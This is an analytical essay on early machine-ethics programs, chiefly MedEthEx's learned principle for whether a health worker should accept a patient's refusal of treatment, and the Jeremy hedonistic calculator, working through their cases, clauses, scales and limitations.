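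### Two patients who refuse an antibiotic

The training in the conference paper begins with two patients who refuse an antibiotic. One refuses because of an irrational fear of medication, and the other because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should try again with the frightened patient and accept the religious patient's decision. The calculation below applies the narrowing procedure by hand, using the duty values from the journal article and assuming the infection is life-threatening in both cases.

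Trying again with the frightened patient scores +2 for non-maleficence, +2 for beneficence and -1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores -2 for non-maleficence, -2 for beneficence and only +1 for autonomy, because his decision is not fully autonomous. Accepting the religious patient's refusal also scores -2 for both non-maleficence and beneficence, but +2 for autonomy. Each row of the table lists the differentials for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

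| Reason for refusing | Right action | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | Try again | 4, 4, -2 | -4, -4, 2 |
| Religious belief | Accept | -4, -4, 3 | 4, 4, -3 |

The program sees the frightened patient first. The most general rule covers his negative example, so some minimum has to rise. Raising the minimum for autonomy would not work, because it would have to go above 2 and the positive example has only -2. Raising the minimum for non-maleficence by one is enough:

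non-maleficence ≥ -3

Raising the minimum for beneficence to -3 would have worked equally well, and nothing in the case favours one over the other.

This rule gives the wrong answer for the religious patient. Trying again has a non-maleficence differential of 4, so it supersedes accepting, while accepting has -4 and fails. The program has to exclude the new negative example (4, 4, -3) without losing the frightened patient's positive example (4, 4, -2). The two differ only in autonomy, so the clause needs a minimum of -2 for autonomy. It still does not cover the religious patient's positive example, which needs a clause of its own. That clause must exclude the frightened patient's negative example (-4, -4, 2), and again only autonomy separates the two. The rule after both cases is:

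- non-maleficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -2, **or**
- autonomy ≥ 3

The stakes are the same for both patients, so the program learns from comparing them only through a one-point difference on the autonomy scale. If the trainer had judged the religious patient's decision to be less than fully autonomous, the two cases would have had the same duty values but opposite answers, and the program could not have learned a rule.

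The rule is still far from usable. Suppose a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some harm and bring some benefit. The differentials are 2, 2 and -2 for trying again and -2, -2 and 2 for accepting the refusal, and both sets meet the first clause. Each action therefore supersedes the other, and the program needs more cases to choose between them.

### The four cases in the journal article

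In the journal article, Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases, including that of the religious patient. Without treatment, the infection would probably kill him, but the worker should still accept his refusal, because a patient should have control over what others do to his body.

Another patient has a virus that must run its course. Medication could only relieve some of his symptoms, and he refuses it because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous because it rests on false information, but the medication would do so little good that the doctor should accept his refusal.

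The next patient has incurable cancer and refuses further chemotherapy, which would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because he will die sooner without treatment and might later regret refusing it.

The last patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. Other people have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career and social life have suffered. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he is resigned to being an outcast. The doctor believes the refusal comes from depression and that surgery could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again to persuade him.

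The table lists each action's values in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. Each differential is the right action's value minus the wrong action's value.

| Refusal | Accept | Try again | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious belief | -2, -2, +2 | +2, +2, -1 | Accept | -4, -4, +3 |
| Symptom relief, false rumours | 0, -1, +1 | 0, +1, -1 | Accept | 0, -2, +2 |
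| Chemotherapy, denial | -1, -1, +1 | +1, +1, -1 | Try again | +2, +2, -2 |
| Facial surgery, depression | 0, -2, +1 | 0, +2, -1 | Try again | 0, +4, -2 |

Swapping the actions gives four negative examples. MedEthEx learned four clauses, one for each case, from these eight examples. "Any" in the table stands for a minimum of -4.

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Learned from |
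|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 | Antibiotic |
| 2 | at least -1 | at least -3 | at least -1 | Symptom relief |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least -2 | Chemotherapy |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least -2 | Facial surgery |

These numbers all come from the negative examples. The program raised each minimum only as far as it needed to, so every minimum above -4 is exactly one higher than a value it had to exclude. Clause 2, for instance, requires at least -1 for non-maleficence because the swapped chemotherapy case has -2. It requires at least -3 for beneficence because the swapped surgery case has -4, and at least -1 for autonomy because the clause's own swapped case has -2.

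To advise on a new case, the program subtracts the duty values of one action from those of the other and checks the differentials against the clauses, then repeats this with the actions reversed. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment out of irrational fear, and the treatment would prevent severe harm but bring no other benefit. Trying again has differentials of 4 for non-maleficence, 0 for beneficence and -2 for autonomy, which meet clause 3. Accepting the refusal has differentials of -4, 0 and 2, which meet none of the clauses. Its autonomy differential is too low for clause 1, its non-maleficence differential is too low for clauses 2 and 3, and its beneficence differential is too low for clause 4. The program therefore recommends trying again, and can cite clause 3 and the chemotherapy case that led to it as the reason.

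### Guesses about unseen cases

Anderson and colleagues picture each case as a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each duty differential. Each differential can take nine values, so the space contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. Each clause covers a block of this space containing at least one positive training example and no negative ones.

Part of each block is common sense, because an action that is preferable with certain differentials should also be preferable when every differential is at least as high. But clauses 2, 3 and 4 extend to values below those of their own training cases. For example, the symptom relief case has an autonomy differential of 2, but clause 2 accepts anything from -1 upwards. Anderson and colleagues call this extension somewhat speculative. They treat the extra space as positive until a negative case turns up in it, and the program then revises the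 clause. They see this as in the spirit of Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

Some of these guesses are wrong outside the refusal dilemma. If two actions have identical duty values, all three differentials are 0, and clause 2 makes each action ethically preferable to the other. The same happens when one action is slightly better on a single duty. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which uses the same kind of principle, allows for the possibility that two clauses favour opposite actions. Such contradictions never occur in the refusal dilemma, because the autonomy differential is always at least 2 in one direction and at most -2 in the other, but anyone using the clauses for another dilemma would have to check for them.

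The minimums also depend on the scale the trainer used, so the clauses are meaningful only for cases coded the same way. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the Andersons' method with a machine that must decide whether to report a patient's refusal to take medication. They score respecting autonomy as +2 and violating it as -2. Reporting then has an autonomy differential of -4, which is too low for any of the four clauses, so a machine that combined these values with MedEthEx's clauses would never report a refusal, however severe the harm. Hooker and Kim's numbers are only an illustration, and a program trained on them would learn different minimums.

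The conference paper reports five training cases instead of four, and a different set of clauses. The two versions may still give the same advice about patients. Anderson and colleagues say that other sets of clauses could also cover all the positive cases, and that their implementation tends to put limits on as few duties as possible. Many differences between clauses have no effect. In the refusal dilemma, for example, the non-maleficence differential is always even, so clause 3 would give the same advice whether its minimum were 1 or 2.

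### The principle in words

Anderson and colleagues translate the four clauses into one principle. A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. They report that the principle also gives the right answer in the 14 cases they did not use for training.

Clauses 3 and 4 set the conditions for trying again. Both require an autonomy differential of at least -2. Trying again has a differential of -3 if the refusal is fully autonomous and -2 if it is not, so both clauses apply only to refusals that are not fully autonomous. Clause 3 also requires a non-maleficence differential of at least 1, which any preventable harm provides. Clause 4 instead requires a beneficence differential of at least 3, which only a significant benefit provides.

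Clauses 1 and 2 set the conditions for accepting a refusal. Accepting a refusal has an autonomy differential of 3 only when the refusal is fully autonomous, so under clause 1 the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal, even if the patient will die. Clause 2 covers refusals that are not fully autonomous, where the treatment would prevent no harm and bring at most some benefit.

For a refusal that is not fully autonomous, the advice is therefore:

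| | No benefit from treatment | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm prevented** | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| **Some harm prevented** | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| **Severe harm prevented** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Some preventable harm is enough to justify challenging a refusal, but the loss of some benefit is not. The worker must therefore classify a bad outcome as a harm or a lost benefit, and the usual definitions of non-maleficence and beneficence do not match the program's. Accepting a refusal does not injure the patient in Ross's sense, since the illness does the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes beneficence as an obligation to act for the benefit of others, often by preventing or removing possible harms, but MedEthEx counts preventing harm under non-maleficence.

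The answer in the chemotherapy case depends on how the patient's earlier death is counted. The team entered it twice, as some harm and as the loss of some benefit, and the answer was to try again to change the patient's mind. One could also say that the cancer causes the harm and that chemotherapy only offers a few extra months. Non-maleficence would then be 0 for both actions. The case would have the same duty values as the case of the patient who believed false rumours about his medication, so the program would advise the doctor to accept the refusal.

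## What the MedEthEx result shows

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases, and the principle gave the right answer in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues say this supports their approach to computing ethics. The strength of that support depends on how hard the 14 cases were and who decided the right answers.

### The 18 verdicts

Under the principle, the health worker should accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 possible combinations of harm, benefit and autonomy, and try again in the other 7.

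| Harm prevented | Benefit | Fully autonomous refusal | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (follows) | Accept (follows) |
| None | Some | Accept (follows) | Accept (training case) |
| None | Significant | Accept (follows) | Try again (training case) |
| Some | None | Accept (follows) | Try again (guess) |
| Some | Some | Accept (follows) | Try again (training case) |
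| Some | Significant | Accept (follows) | Try again (follows) |
| Severe | None | Accept (follows) | Try again (guess) |
| Severe | Some | Accept (follows) | Try again (follows) |
| Severe | Significant | Accept (training case) | Try again (follows) |

The words in brackets compare each verdict with the training cases. "Follows" means a training case already settles the verdict by common sense. For example, the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic is as bad for him as a refusal can be on this scale, and the worker should still accept it. Every other fully autonomous refusal is less bad for the patient, so the worker should accept those too. This training case settles eight of the 14 untested cases.

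The same reasoning gives the answer in four more cases. If the worker should accept the refusal of a patient who believes false rumours about a mildly useful drug, the worker should also accept it when the drug is useless. And if the worker should try again when a treatment would prevent some harm and bring some benefit, there is even more reason to try again when the harm or the benefit is greater. Any learning method that followed this ordering would have got these 12 cases right.

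The training cases did not determine the program's answer in the remaining two cases. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without bringing any other benefit. The nearest training case was the chemotherapy patient, who stood to suffer some harm and lose some benefit. The clause that MedEthEx learned from his case needed a minimum for non-maleficence, but its minimum for beneficence could have been anything from -4 to 2. The program left it at -4 because it sets limits on as few duties as possible. If the minimum had been 1 or 2, no clause would have applied to the two remaining cases, and the program would have given no advice about them.

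A much simpler rule does almost as well. Under it, the worker accepts every fully autonomous refusal and challenges every other one, without considering harm or benefit. This gives the right answer in 16 of the 18 cases and in 13 of the 14 untested ones. The untested case it gets wrong is the refusal of a treatment that would neither prevent harm nor bring any benefit, which a health worker would be very unlikely to recommend.

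Wallach (2007) called MedEthEx a lovely little logical system that works in "a very confined ethical universe". He put the number of possible cases at 16. He did not explain the figure, but excluding the two cases in which the treatment does nothing leaves 16.

### Where the right answers came from

The Andersons later explained that they had worked out the right answers from the discussion of similar cases in Buchanan and Brock's book, and had assumed that bioethicists agreed on them. The training and test answers therefore both came from the book and the team's own ethicist. A match on the test cases shows that the principle extends the team's judgments consistently, but it is weaker evidence that other ethicists would agree. The Andersons did not ask outside ethicists until they built GenEth.

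*Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1989) also deals with a different question from MedEthEx. It is mainly about patients who cannot decide for themselves, and the ten pages that Anderson and colleagues cite come from a chapter on what competence is, what standard a patient has to meet and who should judge whether he meets it. MedEthEx assumes a competent patient, and the worker only has to decide whether to talk to him again.

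The argument of those pages is known partly through its critics Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, who quote it at length in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990). Buchanan and Brock raise the standard of competence as the risk increases, so they accept that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it. The MedEthEx team had to turn this view about who should make a decision into a view about when to reopen one. That step is reasonable, since a worker has more reason to question a doubtful refusal when the refusal is dangerous. But the step was the team's own, so the 18 answers are not solely Buchanan and Brock's.

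Culver and Gert rejected this view because they thought competence belongs to the person and should not change with the choice he makes. They also thought a doctor may overrule a competent patient's refusal if it is seriously irrational, meaning that it will lead to death or to serious and permanent injury and the patient has no adequate reason for accepting that harm.

One of their examples is a depressed man who wants to live and knows that electroconvulsive therapy would probably cure him. He understands that the treatment is much less risky than going without it, but he dreads it too much to sign the consent form. Culver and Gert would treat him anyway. Under MedEthEx's principle, the doctor should at least try again to change his mind rather than simply accept his refusal, because an irrational fear makes a refusal less than fully autonomous.

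MedEthEx's advice would differ from Culver and Gert's for a patient who is calm, fully informed and under no pressure, and who refuses a life-saving treatment because a coin came up tails. Culver and Gert say that a competent person who decides by tossing a coin is still competent. His refusal seems to meet all three of the Andersons' conditions for full autonomy, so MedEthEx would advise the doctor to accept it. Culver and Gert would presumably call the refusal seriously irrational and overrule it, so they would surely allow the doctor to talk to him again first.

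Culver and Gert would probably respect the religious patient's refusal, however, because they count a reason as adequate if any significant group of competent people regards it as adequate. MedEthEx cannot distinguish him from the man with the coin. If both face death without treatment, their cases have the same duty values, because the program records whether a decision is autonomous but not how good the reasons for it are.

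Culver and Gert also believed that almost everyone, including doctors, lawyers and judges, would agree with them about which refusals to overrule. So both they and the Andersons appealed to a consensus, but their views conflict on at least one kind of case.

The dispute was still open 25 years later. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015), Govert den Hartogh wrote that it was still unsettled whether the standard of competence should rise with the risk. He proposed deciding whether to respect a choice by weighing together the harm it would do, its importance to the person's own values, the infringement of autonomy in overruling it, and the person's ability to decide. On this view, a sufficiently serious harm could justify interfering even with someone who decides well. MedEthEx's first clause rules out such interference because it accepts every fully autonomous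 refusal, whatever the harm.

These disagreements mostly concern the fully autonomous refusals, which make up half the table. The verdicts in those cases do follow the law as Culver and Gert describe it, under which a competent patient may make any decision he wants. They are therefore safe answers for an adviser in a hospital, but this means half of the program's correct verdicts restate existing law.

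### Was the principle new?

The Andersons wrote that the principle agreed with Buchanan and Brock's judgments in cases it had not been trained on. They claimed this gave only preliminary support to the hypothesis that a machine can learn a principle from some cases and use it to find the acceptable action in others. They made a bolder claim about the principle itself, which they said was implicit in ethicists' judgments but, to their knowledge, had never been stated.

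That may well be true of the exact wording. The general idea was older, however. Culver and Gert describe a "sliding-scale model" that James Drane published in 1985, with three levels:

- **Safe and clearly beneficial treatment:** the patient need only be aware of his situation and assent.
- **Uncertain or somewhat risky treatment, or a choice between alternatives:** the patient must understand the options and be able to decide on that basis.
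- **A dangerous decision that seems irrational to doctors and the public:** the patient must give reasons that connect the medical facts with his own values.

Drane presented this as a scale of competence. Culver and Gert object that it is really a scale of when to abide by a patient's decision, which makes it very similar to MedEthEx's principle. MedEthEx's scale has two steps. The worker accepts even a refusal that is not fully autonomous when little is at stake, but accepts only a fully autonomous refusal when more is at stake. Buchanan and Brock defended a similar view, and the team drew its answers from them, so it is not surprising that the program found this kind of rule.

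MedEthEx's contribution was to set separate thresholds for harm and lost benefit. Any preventable harm justifies trying again, but a lost benefit does so only if it is significant. Neither Drane's scale nor Buchanan and Brock's balance of risks and benefits, as Culver and Gert report them, sets separate thresholds.

Anderson and colleagues say that this difference supports Ross's view that violations of non-maleficence carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The training cases do not show it. Give one point for some harm or some benefit, and two points for severe harm or significant benefit. Then tell the worker to accept every fully autonomous refusal, and to challenge any other refusal when the points add up to at least two. This rule treats harm and benefit as equals, and it fits all four training cases:

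| Training case | Fully autonomous? | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious belief | Yes | 4 | Accept |
| Symptom relief, false rumours | No | 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, denial | No | 2 | Try again |
| Facial surgery, depression | No | 2 | Try again |

The equal-points rule differs from MedEthEx's principle in only one of the 18 cases. In that case, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent some harm but bring no benefit. The equal-points rule gives the case one point and accepts the refusal, while MedEthEx advises trying again. This is also one of the two cases in which the program had to guess. The support for Ross therefore depends on a single verdict, which the program reached through its preference for short clauses and the team judged to be right.

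### Could weights have done the same job?

Anderson and colleagues claim that linear weights cannot express how the duties are related. They give no proof in the journal article, but MedEthEx's verdicts provide a way to test the claim.

Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. In the team's coding, severe harm gives a differential of 4 in favour of trying again and some harm gives 2. Benefit works in the same way. A fully autonomous refusal gives a differential of 3 in favour of accepting, and any other refusal gives 2. The worker should accept when the weighted differential for autonomy is larger than the other two combined. Three of the 18 verdicts are enough to show that no weights will work:

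- The worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even if it leads to severe harm, with no benefit at stake. So 3a > 4n.
- The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and leads to some harm, with no benefit at stake. So 2n > 2a, which means n > a.
- The worker should accept a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the treatment would do nothing. So 2a > 0, which means that a is positive.

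If n is greater than a, then 4n is greater than 4a. The first condition would then require 3a > 4a, which is impossible for a positive number. The Andersons were therefore right about their own figures. The four training cases alone lead to the same contradiction, so a program that used a weighted sum would have failed during training.

The proof depends on the numbers for autonomy, though. The trouble is that a fully autonomous refusal scores only one and a half times as much as any other refusal, and it has to outweigh everything on the other side. Suppose that it gave a differential of 9 instead of 3. Weights of 1.5 for autonomy, 2 for non-maleficence and 1 for beneficence would then reproduce the whole table:

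| Refusal | Score for accepting | Score for trying again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 | At most 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12 | Always accept |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, at most some benefit | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | At most 1 × 2 = 2 | Accept |
| Not fully autonomous, no harm, significant benefit | 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Try again |
| Not fully autonomous, any harm | 3 | At least 2 × 2 = 4 | Try again |

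Any differential above 6 would work with suitable weights. A scale from -2 to +2 allows a differential of at most 4, but a solution also exists within that scale. Suppose that challenging a fully autonomous refusal counts as a serious violation of autonomy (-2), challenging any other refusal counts as no violation (0), and the values for accepting stay at +2 and +1. The two differentials are then 4 and 1, and weights of 7 for autonomy, 4 for non-maleficence and 2 for beneficence give the right verdict in all 18 cases.

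This coding is not obviously worse than the original. One could argue that a doctor who corrects a false rumour does nothing against the patient's autonomy and may even help him exercise it. But the coding does give up the team's rule of reserving -2 for forced treatment.

A weighted sum can work even with the original coding if it includes a constant. One such sum is 10 times the autonomy differential, minus twice the non-maleficence differential, minus the beneficence differential (the last two taken in favour of trying again). The refusal is accepted if the result is more than 17. This constant removes most of the points that every refusal gets simply for being what the patient wants. It leaves a fully autonomous refusal with 13 points to weigh against harm and benefit, and any other refusal with 3.

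So weights fail to reproduce the ethicists' verdicts only because full autonomy is coded as 3 and partial autonomy as 2. The Andersons needed those numbers only to rank the two kinds of refusal, and they never argued that one should count exactly one and a half times as much as the other. Learned thresholds have an advantage here because they depend much less on such ratios. If full autonomy gave a differential of 9, MedEthEx's clauses would give the same advice unchanged.

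### Outside the refusal dilemma

Anderson and colleagues planned to find out whether the principle works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. The contradictions that clause 2 can produce would make this harder.

If two actions are equal in beneficence and autonomy, and the first is one point better on non-maleficence, the first should clearly win. Its differentials are 1 for non-maleficence and 0 for the other two duties. These meet clause 3, which requires at least 1 for non-maleficence and at least -2 for autonomy. But when the second action is compared with the first, the differential for non-maleficence is -1 and the others are still 0. These meet clause 2, which requires at least -1 for non-maleficence, -3 for beneficence and -1 for autonomy. Each action therefore supersedes the other.

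Under Clause 2, an action can be ethically preferable to another even though it is one point worse on non-maleficence, three points worse on beneficence and one point worse on autonomy. The principle also makes the better action preferable to the worse one, so it contradicts itself. In 151 of the 729 possible combinations of differentials, or about one in five, the four printed clauses make each action preferable to the other.

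Some of these contradictions would be easy to remove. If a trainer entered the first example as a new case, the program could exclude the wrong answer by raising clause 2's minimum for non-maleficence from -1 to 0. All 18 verdicts about refusals would stay the same.

Others would take more than that. Suppose a patient leaves the choice of treatment to his doctor, and one drug would greatly improve his life but cause severe harm, which withholding it would prevent. Withholding the drug scores +2 for non-maleficence and -2 for beneficence, and giving it scores the reverse. If both options score the same for autonomy, the differentials for withholding are 4, -4 and 0, which meet clause 3. Those for giving the drug are -4, 4 and 0, which meet clause 4, so the principle recommends both options.

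Ross had this conflict in mind when he ranked not injuring people above helping them. In the refusal dilemma, the treatment both prevents harm and brings benefit, so the two duties never favour opposite actions. The original training cases therefore contain no information about how much benefit can justify how much harm, and ethicists would have to agree on that before extending the principle to the doctor's choice of drug.

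## When users and designers supply the estimates

Jeremy can total a list of labels, and MedEthEx can turn three duty values into advice, but neither program can gather information about the people involved. The Andersons wanted to know how a machine could work out the right action from information it was given. They regarded gathering that information as a separate problem, one that people also face, and left it to artificial intelligence research in general. Anderson and colleagues claim only that a machine can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person who has the same data.

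### The case for a separate problem

There are good reasons for this position. Facts alone do not tell anyone what to do, so the moral theory has to be worked out as well. A person who tries to maximise pleasure also has to guess how others will feel, so missing information is a problem for anyone who follows the theory, not just for a program. Separating the estimates from the theory also makes mistakes easier to trace. If Jeremy recommends a party that ruins the neighbour's night, one can check whether the user misjudged the neighbour or the theory gave her too little weight. A better source of estimates could later replace a poor one without any change to the formula. Anderson and colleagues add that health workers will probably have the information they need to judge whether a case involves a duty and how strongly.

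The argument works best for Jeremy's likelihood labels. Two people with opposite moral views could agree on whether the neighbour will be at home tonight, because that is a question of fact. The argument works less well for the pleasure labels, because nobody can check them, and worst for MedEthEx's duty values. Before a worker can enter +2 for respect for autonomy, she has to decide that the patient understands his situation well enough and is free enough of pressure and fear. How much understanding is enough is partly a moral question.

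People need only some of the information that the programs need. Someone who follows Bentham needs to know roughly how an action will affect others, but can see that a death is far worse than a dull evening without having a number for either. Someone who follows Ross judges the case as a whole and never needs a separate value for each duty. The programs need the same facts as a person, but somebody must also convert those facts into numbers.

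### Who makes which choices

The user does some of this conversion for each new case. The designers did the rest when they wrote the program.

| Choice | Jeremy | MedEthEx |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions to compare | User | Designers: accept the refusal or try again |
| Whose welfare counts | User | Designers: the patient's only |
| How good or bad an effect is | User, from five labels | User, by answering questions |
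| How likely an effect is | User, from three labels | Designers wrote "likely" into the duty values |
| What number each answer stands for | Designers | Designers |

MedEthEx leaves its user much less to decide, but its designers' choices are easy to overlook. Its values for non-maleficence cover only harm to the patient. If the patient has a contagious infection, the worker cannot enter the danger to everyone else on the ward, and the program will still advise her to accept a fully autonomous refusal. She also cannot ask about a third option, such as waiting until he is in less pain. Jeremy's user could enter the other patients and the extra option, but only if they thought of them.

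### One label in Jeremy

Small changes in the labels can reverse Jeremy's advice. Suppose you want to give a friend a good evening. An open-air concert would be very pleasurable for her but, because of possible rain, only somewhat likely to go ahead, so it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Dinner at your house would be somewhat pleasurable and very likely to go ahead, so it scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Jeremy recommends the concert. If you change the concert to "not very likely", it scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and Jeremy recommends dinner.

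That is the right response if the forecast has got worse, but the advice can also change when it hasn't. With dinner at 0.8, the concert ties with dinner at a probability of 40%, between the numbers for "somewhat likely" and "not very likely". Two users who both put the chance at 40% may choose different labels and get opposite advice.

The result is just as sensitive to the pleasure labels. Dinner wins if the user lowers the concert to "somewhat pleasurable", which cuts its score to 0.5, or raises dinner to "very pleasurable", which lifts its score to 1.6. So three of the four labels in this example can each reverse the result when the user moves them by one step.

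The result also depends on the numbers the designers assign to each label. If "very pleasurable" stood for 1.5 instead of 2, the concert would score 0.75 and dinner would score higher, even though the user had chosen the same labels. The published values make a very pleasurable experience worth twice as much as a somewhat pleasurable one, but this ratio is only a convention.

### The ends of the scale

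Consequentialist theories judge actions by their results. In Tolmeijer's example, a group of teenagers harasses an elderly man on the subway, and a woman helps him. A consequentialist approves of her action because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' amusement.

Jeremy might give a different answer. If the man is very likely to find the harassment very displeasurable, he contributes -1.6 to the total for staying out of it. Three teenagers who are very likely to find it somewhat pleasurable contribute 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so staying out of it scores 0.8. If stepping in scores 0 for everybody, Jeremy recommends letting the harassment continue. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of how computer scientists have used ethical principles, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) object to hedonistic programs because humiliating one person might please everyone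 else.

The sum would be the same if the teenagers were killing him, because the scale stops at -2, so three mildly pleased teenagers would outweigh his death. A user could avoid this result by entering the man's survival as very pleasurable, which gives stepping in a score of 1.6 and raises the number of teenagers needed to outweigh his life from three to five. But the labels do not make clear whether staying alive is a pleasure worth +2 or the normal state of affairs, worth 0.

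The likelihood scale has a similar problem. Its lowest value is 0.2, so a user who enters a one-in-a-million risk makes it 200,000 times too large. Suppose you would have to drive to the concert, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian on the way. The pedestrian contributes -2 × 0.2 = -0.4, which lowers the concert's score from 1.0 to 0.6, so dinner wins instead of the concert. Jeremy gives the death far too little weight and far too high a probability, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

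In the version of the formula that includes duration, the number of days can outweigh the other factors. The intensity of a displeasure can only double, from -1 to -2, and its likelihood can only quadruple, from 0.2 to 0.8, but its duration can range from one day to fifty years, a factor of more than 18,000. A mild annoyance that is very likely to last a year scores -292, while an equally likely day of agony scores -1.6. If you expect the neighbour's irritation to last a month and it lasts a week, you overstate its score more than fourfold, which is more than adjusting the intensity could correct. A user who has to enter whole days must also count ten minutes of pain either as a full day, which is 144 times too long, or as nothing.

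### What a better scale would leave unsolved

A designer could extend the scale so that a death scored -100,000, but then somebody would have to decide how many pleasant evenings would offset one death. Jeremy's five labels let the user avoid that question, but the program then gives an absurd answer.

Tolmeijer mentions the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for the person's health. With QALYs in place of labels, a death that took forty healthy years from someone would count as -40, and no number of amused teenagers could outweigh it, because amusement is not a health benefit. But the friend's enjoyment of the concert would also count as zero, so the program could no longer help with the choice between concert and dinner. Tolmeijer warns that different measures can give different answers. It may also be wrong to add the numbers up, even if every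 consequence has one.

It is also hard to decide which consequences to count and how far into the future to follow them. In Jeremy, an outcome that would have happened whatever anyone did cancels out if the user enters it under every action, but can change which action scores highest if the user enters it under only one. MedEthEx handles this better, because its negative values cover only harm the worker could have prevented and benefits the other action would have brought.

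Woodgate and Ajmeri add that it may be unclear whose consequences matter, and that thinkers disagree about what is good. It could be pleasure, satisfying preferences, developing a person's capacities, or several separate goods, such as knowledge and beauty. Both surveys also mention the computation required, which is negligible for a program as simple as Jeremy.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

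Jeremy adds up ratings as if each label meant the same for everybody. Suppose two flatmates disagree about music in the evening. Ana is very likely to find it somewhat pleasurable, and Ben is very likely to find it somewhat displeasurable. The total is 0.8 - 0.8 = 0, which ties with silence. But if Ben's displeasure is twice as strong as Ana's pleasure, silence is better.

It is hard to see how anyone could compare Ben's dislike of the music with Ana's enjoyment of it. Ben's behaviour shows only how much he dislikes the music compared with other things he dislikes. He may, for example, prefer an hour of it to an hour of washing up. Economists say that a person's choices determine a scale of preferences except for its zero point and unit. Adding Ana's number to Ben's is therefore like adding two lengths without knowing which is in inches and which is in centimetres.

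In practice one user picks the labels for everybody. This provides a common standard, but it is that user's own, so if Ana is the user, Ben may have reason to object. If each flatmate chose their own labels, whoever used the extreme labels more freely would have more influence. A designer could correct for this by rescaling each person's answers so that their best outcome always scores 2 and their worst -2. But then someone with a slight preference for silence would count as much as someone whose migraine makes the music unbearable.

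MedEthEx doesn't have to compare benefits between people because it considers the welfare of only one person. A program that had to share out a scarce treatment would need to compare how much different patients would benefit.

### Questions in place of numbers

Anderson and colleagues did not expect a nurse to know whether a harm was a -1 or a -2, so they designed an interface that asks the user questions about the case and converts the answers into duty values, using knowledge that the designers obtained from ethicists. Each duty has its own finite-state automaton, which works like a flow chart. Every answer leads either to another question or to an end point, which is a duty value or a request for more information.

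The test case is the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic. Here the drug would probably prevent moderate complications. The questions below are worded for illustration, but they follow the team's conditions for autonomy and its definitions of harm and benefit.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does he understand his illness and what will probably happen without the drug? | Yes |
| Do other people or a lack of money put pressure on him? | No |
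| Do pain, medication or irrational fears affect his decision? | No |
| Are the values behind his decision likely to change? | No |
| How much harm would the drug probably prevent? | Some |
| How much would it probably improve his quality of life? | Somewhat |

Based on the first four answers, MedEthEx treats the refusal as fully autonomous. The autonomy differential for accepting it is therefore 3, which satisfies the first clause of the program's principle, so MedEthEx advises the worker to accept the refusal.

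Suppose the worker thinks that the patient's belief is likely to change. The team counts values that are likely to change as an internal constraint, along with pain and irrational fear, so the refusal is no longer fully autonomous. Accepting it now scores only +1 for autonomy, the autonomy differential falls to 2, and the first clause no longer applies. The differentials for trying again are 2, 2 and -2, as for the cancer patient in denial, and the program advises the worker to try again. The illness, the drug and the patient's present belief are the same as before, so the new advice results only from the worker's forecast of his future religious views.

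The questions are still an improvement on asking for numbers. They remind a worker to consider family pressure or money, and two workers who give the same answers will get the same advice. But the flow chart also contains moral decisions. Its designers decided that one failed condition makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, and that failing one condition counts the same as failing all of them. A patient whose faith may be wavering therefore gets the same +1 as one who is misinformed, frightened and heavily medicated.

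The flow chart also does not record the worker's doubts. Suppose she is 90% sure of each of the four answers about autonomy, and her doubts are independent. She will give all four answers in the patient's favour, and the program will treat his refusal as fully autonomous, although the chance that all four are correct is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

### Moral judgments inside factual questions

Changing only the answer about autonomy reverses MedEthEx's advice in 14 of the 18 possible cases. Moving the harm up or down by one level can reverse the advice in only 4 cases, and moving the benefit by one level can reverse it in only 2.

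The questions about autonomy, such as whether a fear is irrational or whether a patient understands enough, leave the most room for moral opinion. A worker's opinions can even affect the forecast about the patient's beliefs. A worker who thinks it is wrong to risk one's health for a religious doctrine may be quicker to conclude that the patient will grow out of it.

Moral views do seem to affect factual answers in this way. *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation* describes a study in which participants read about a surgeon who removes organs from a comatose patient. Those who were more favourable to organ transplantation were more likely to believe that the patient was already dead and that removing the organs did not cause the death. Those who were less favourable to euthanasia tended towards the opposite conclusions. Participants randomly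 assigned to a morally bad version of the story agreed more strongly that the surgeon was responsible for the death. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person interprets the facts.

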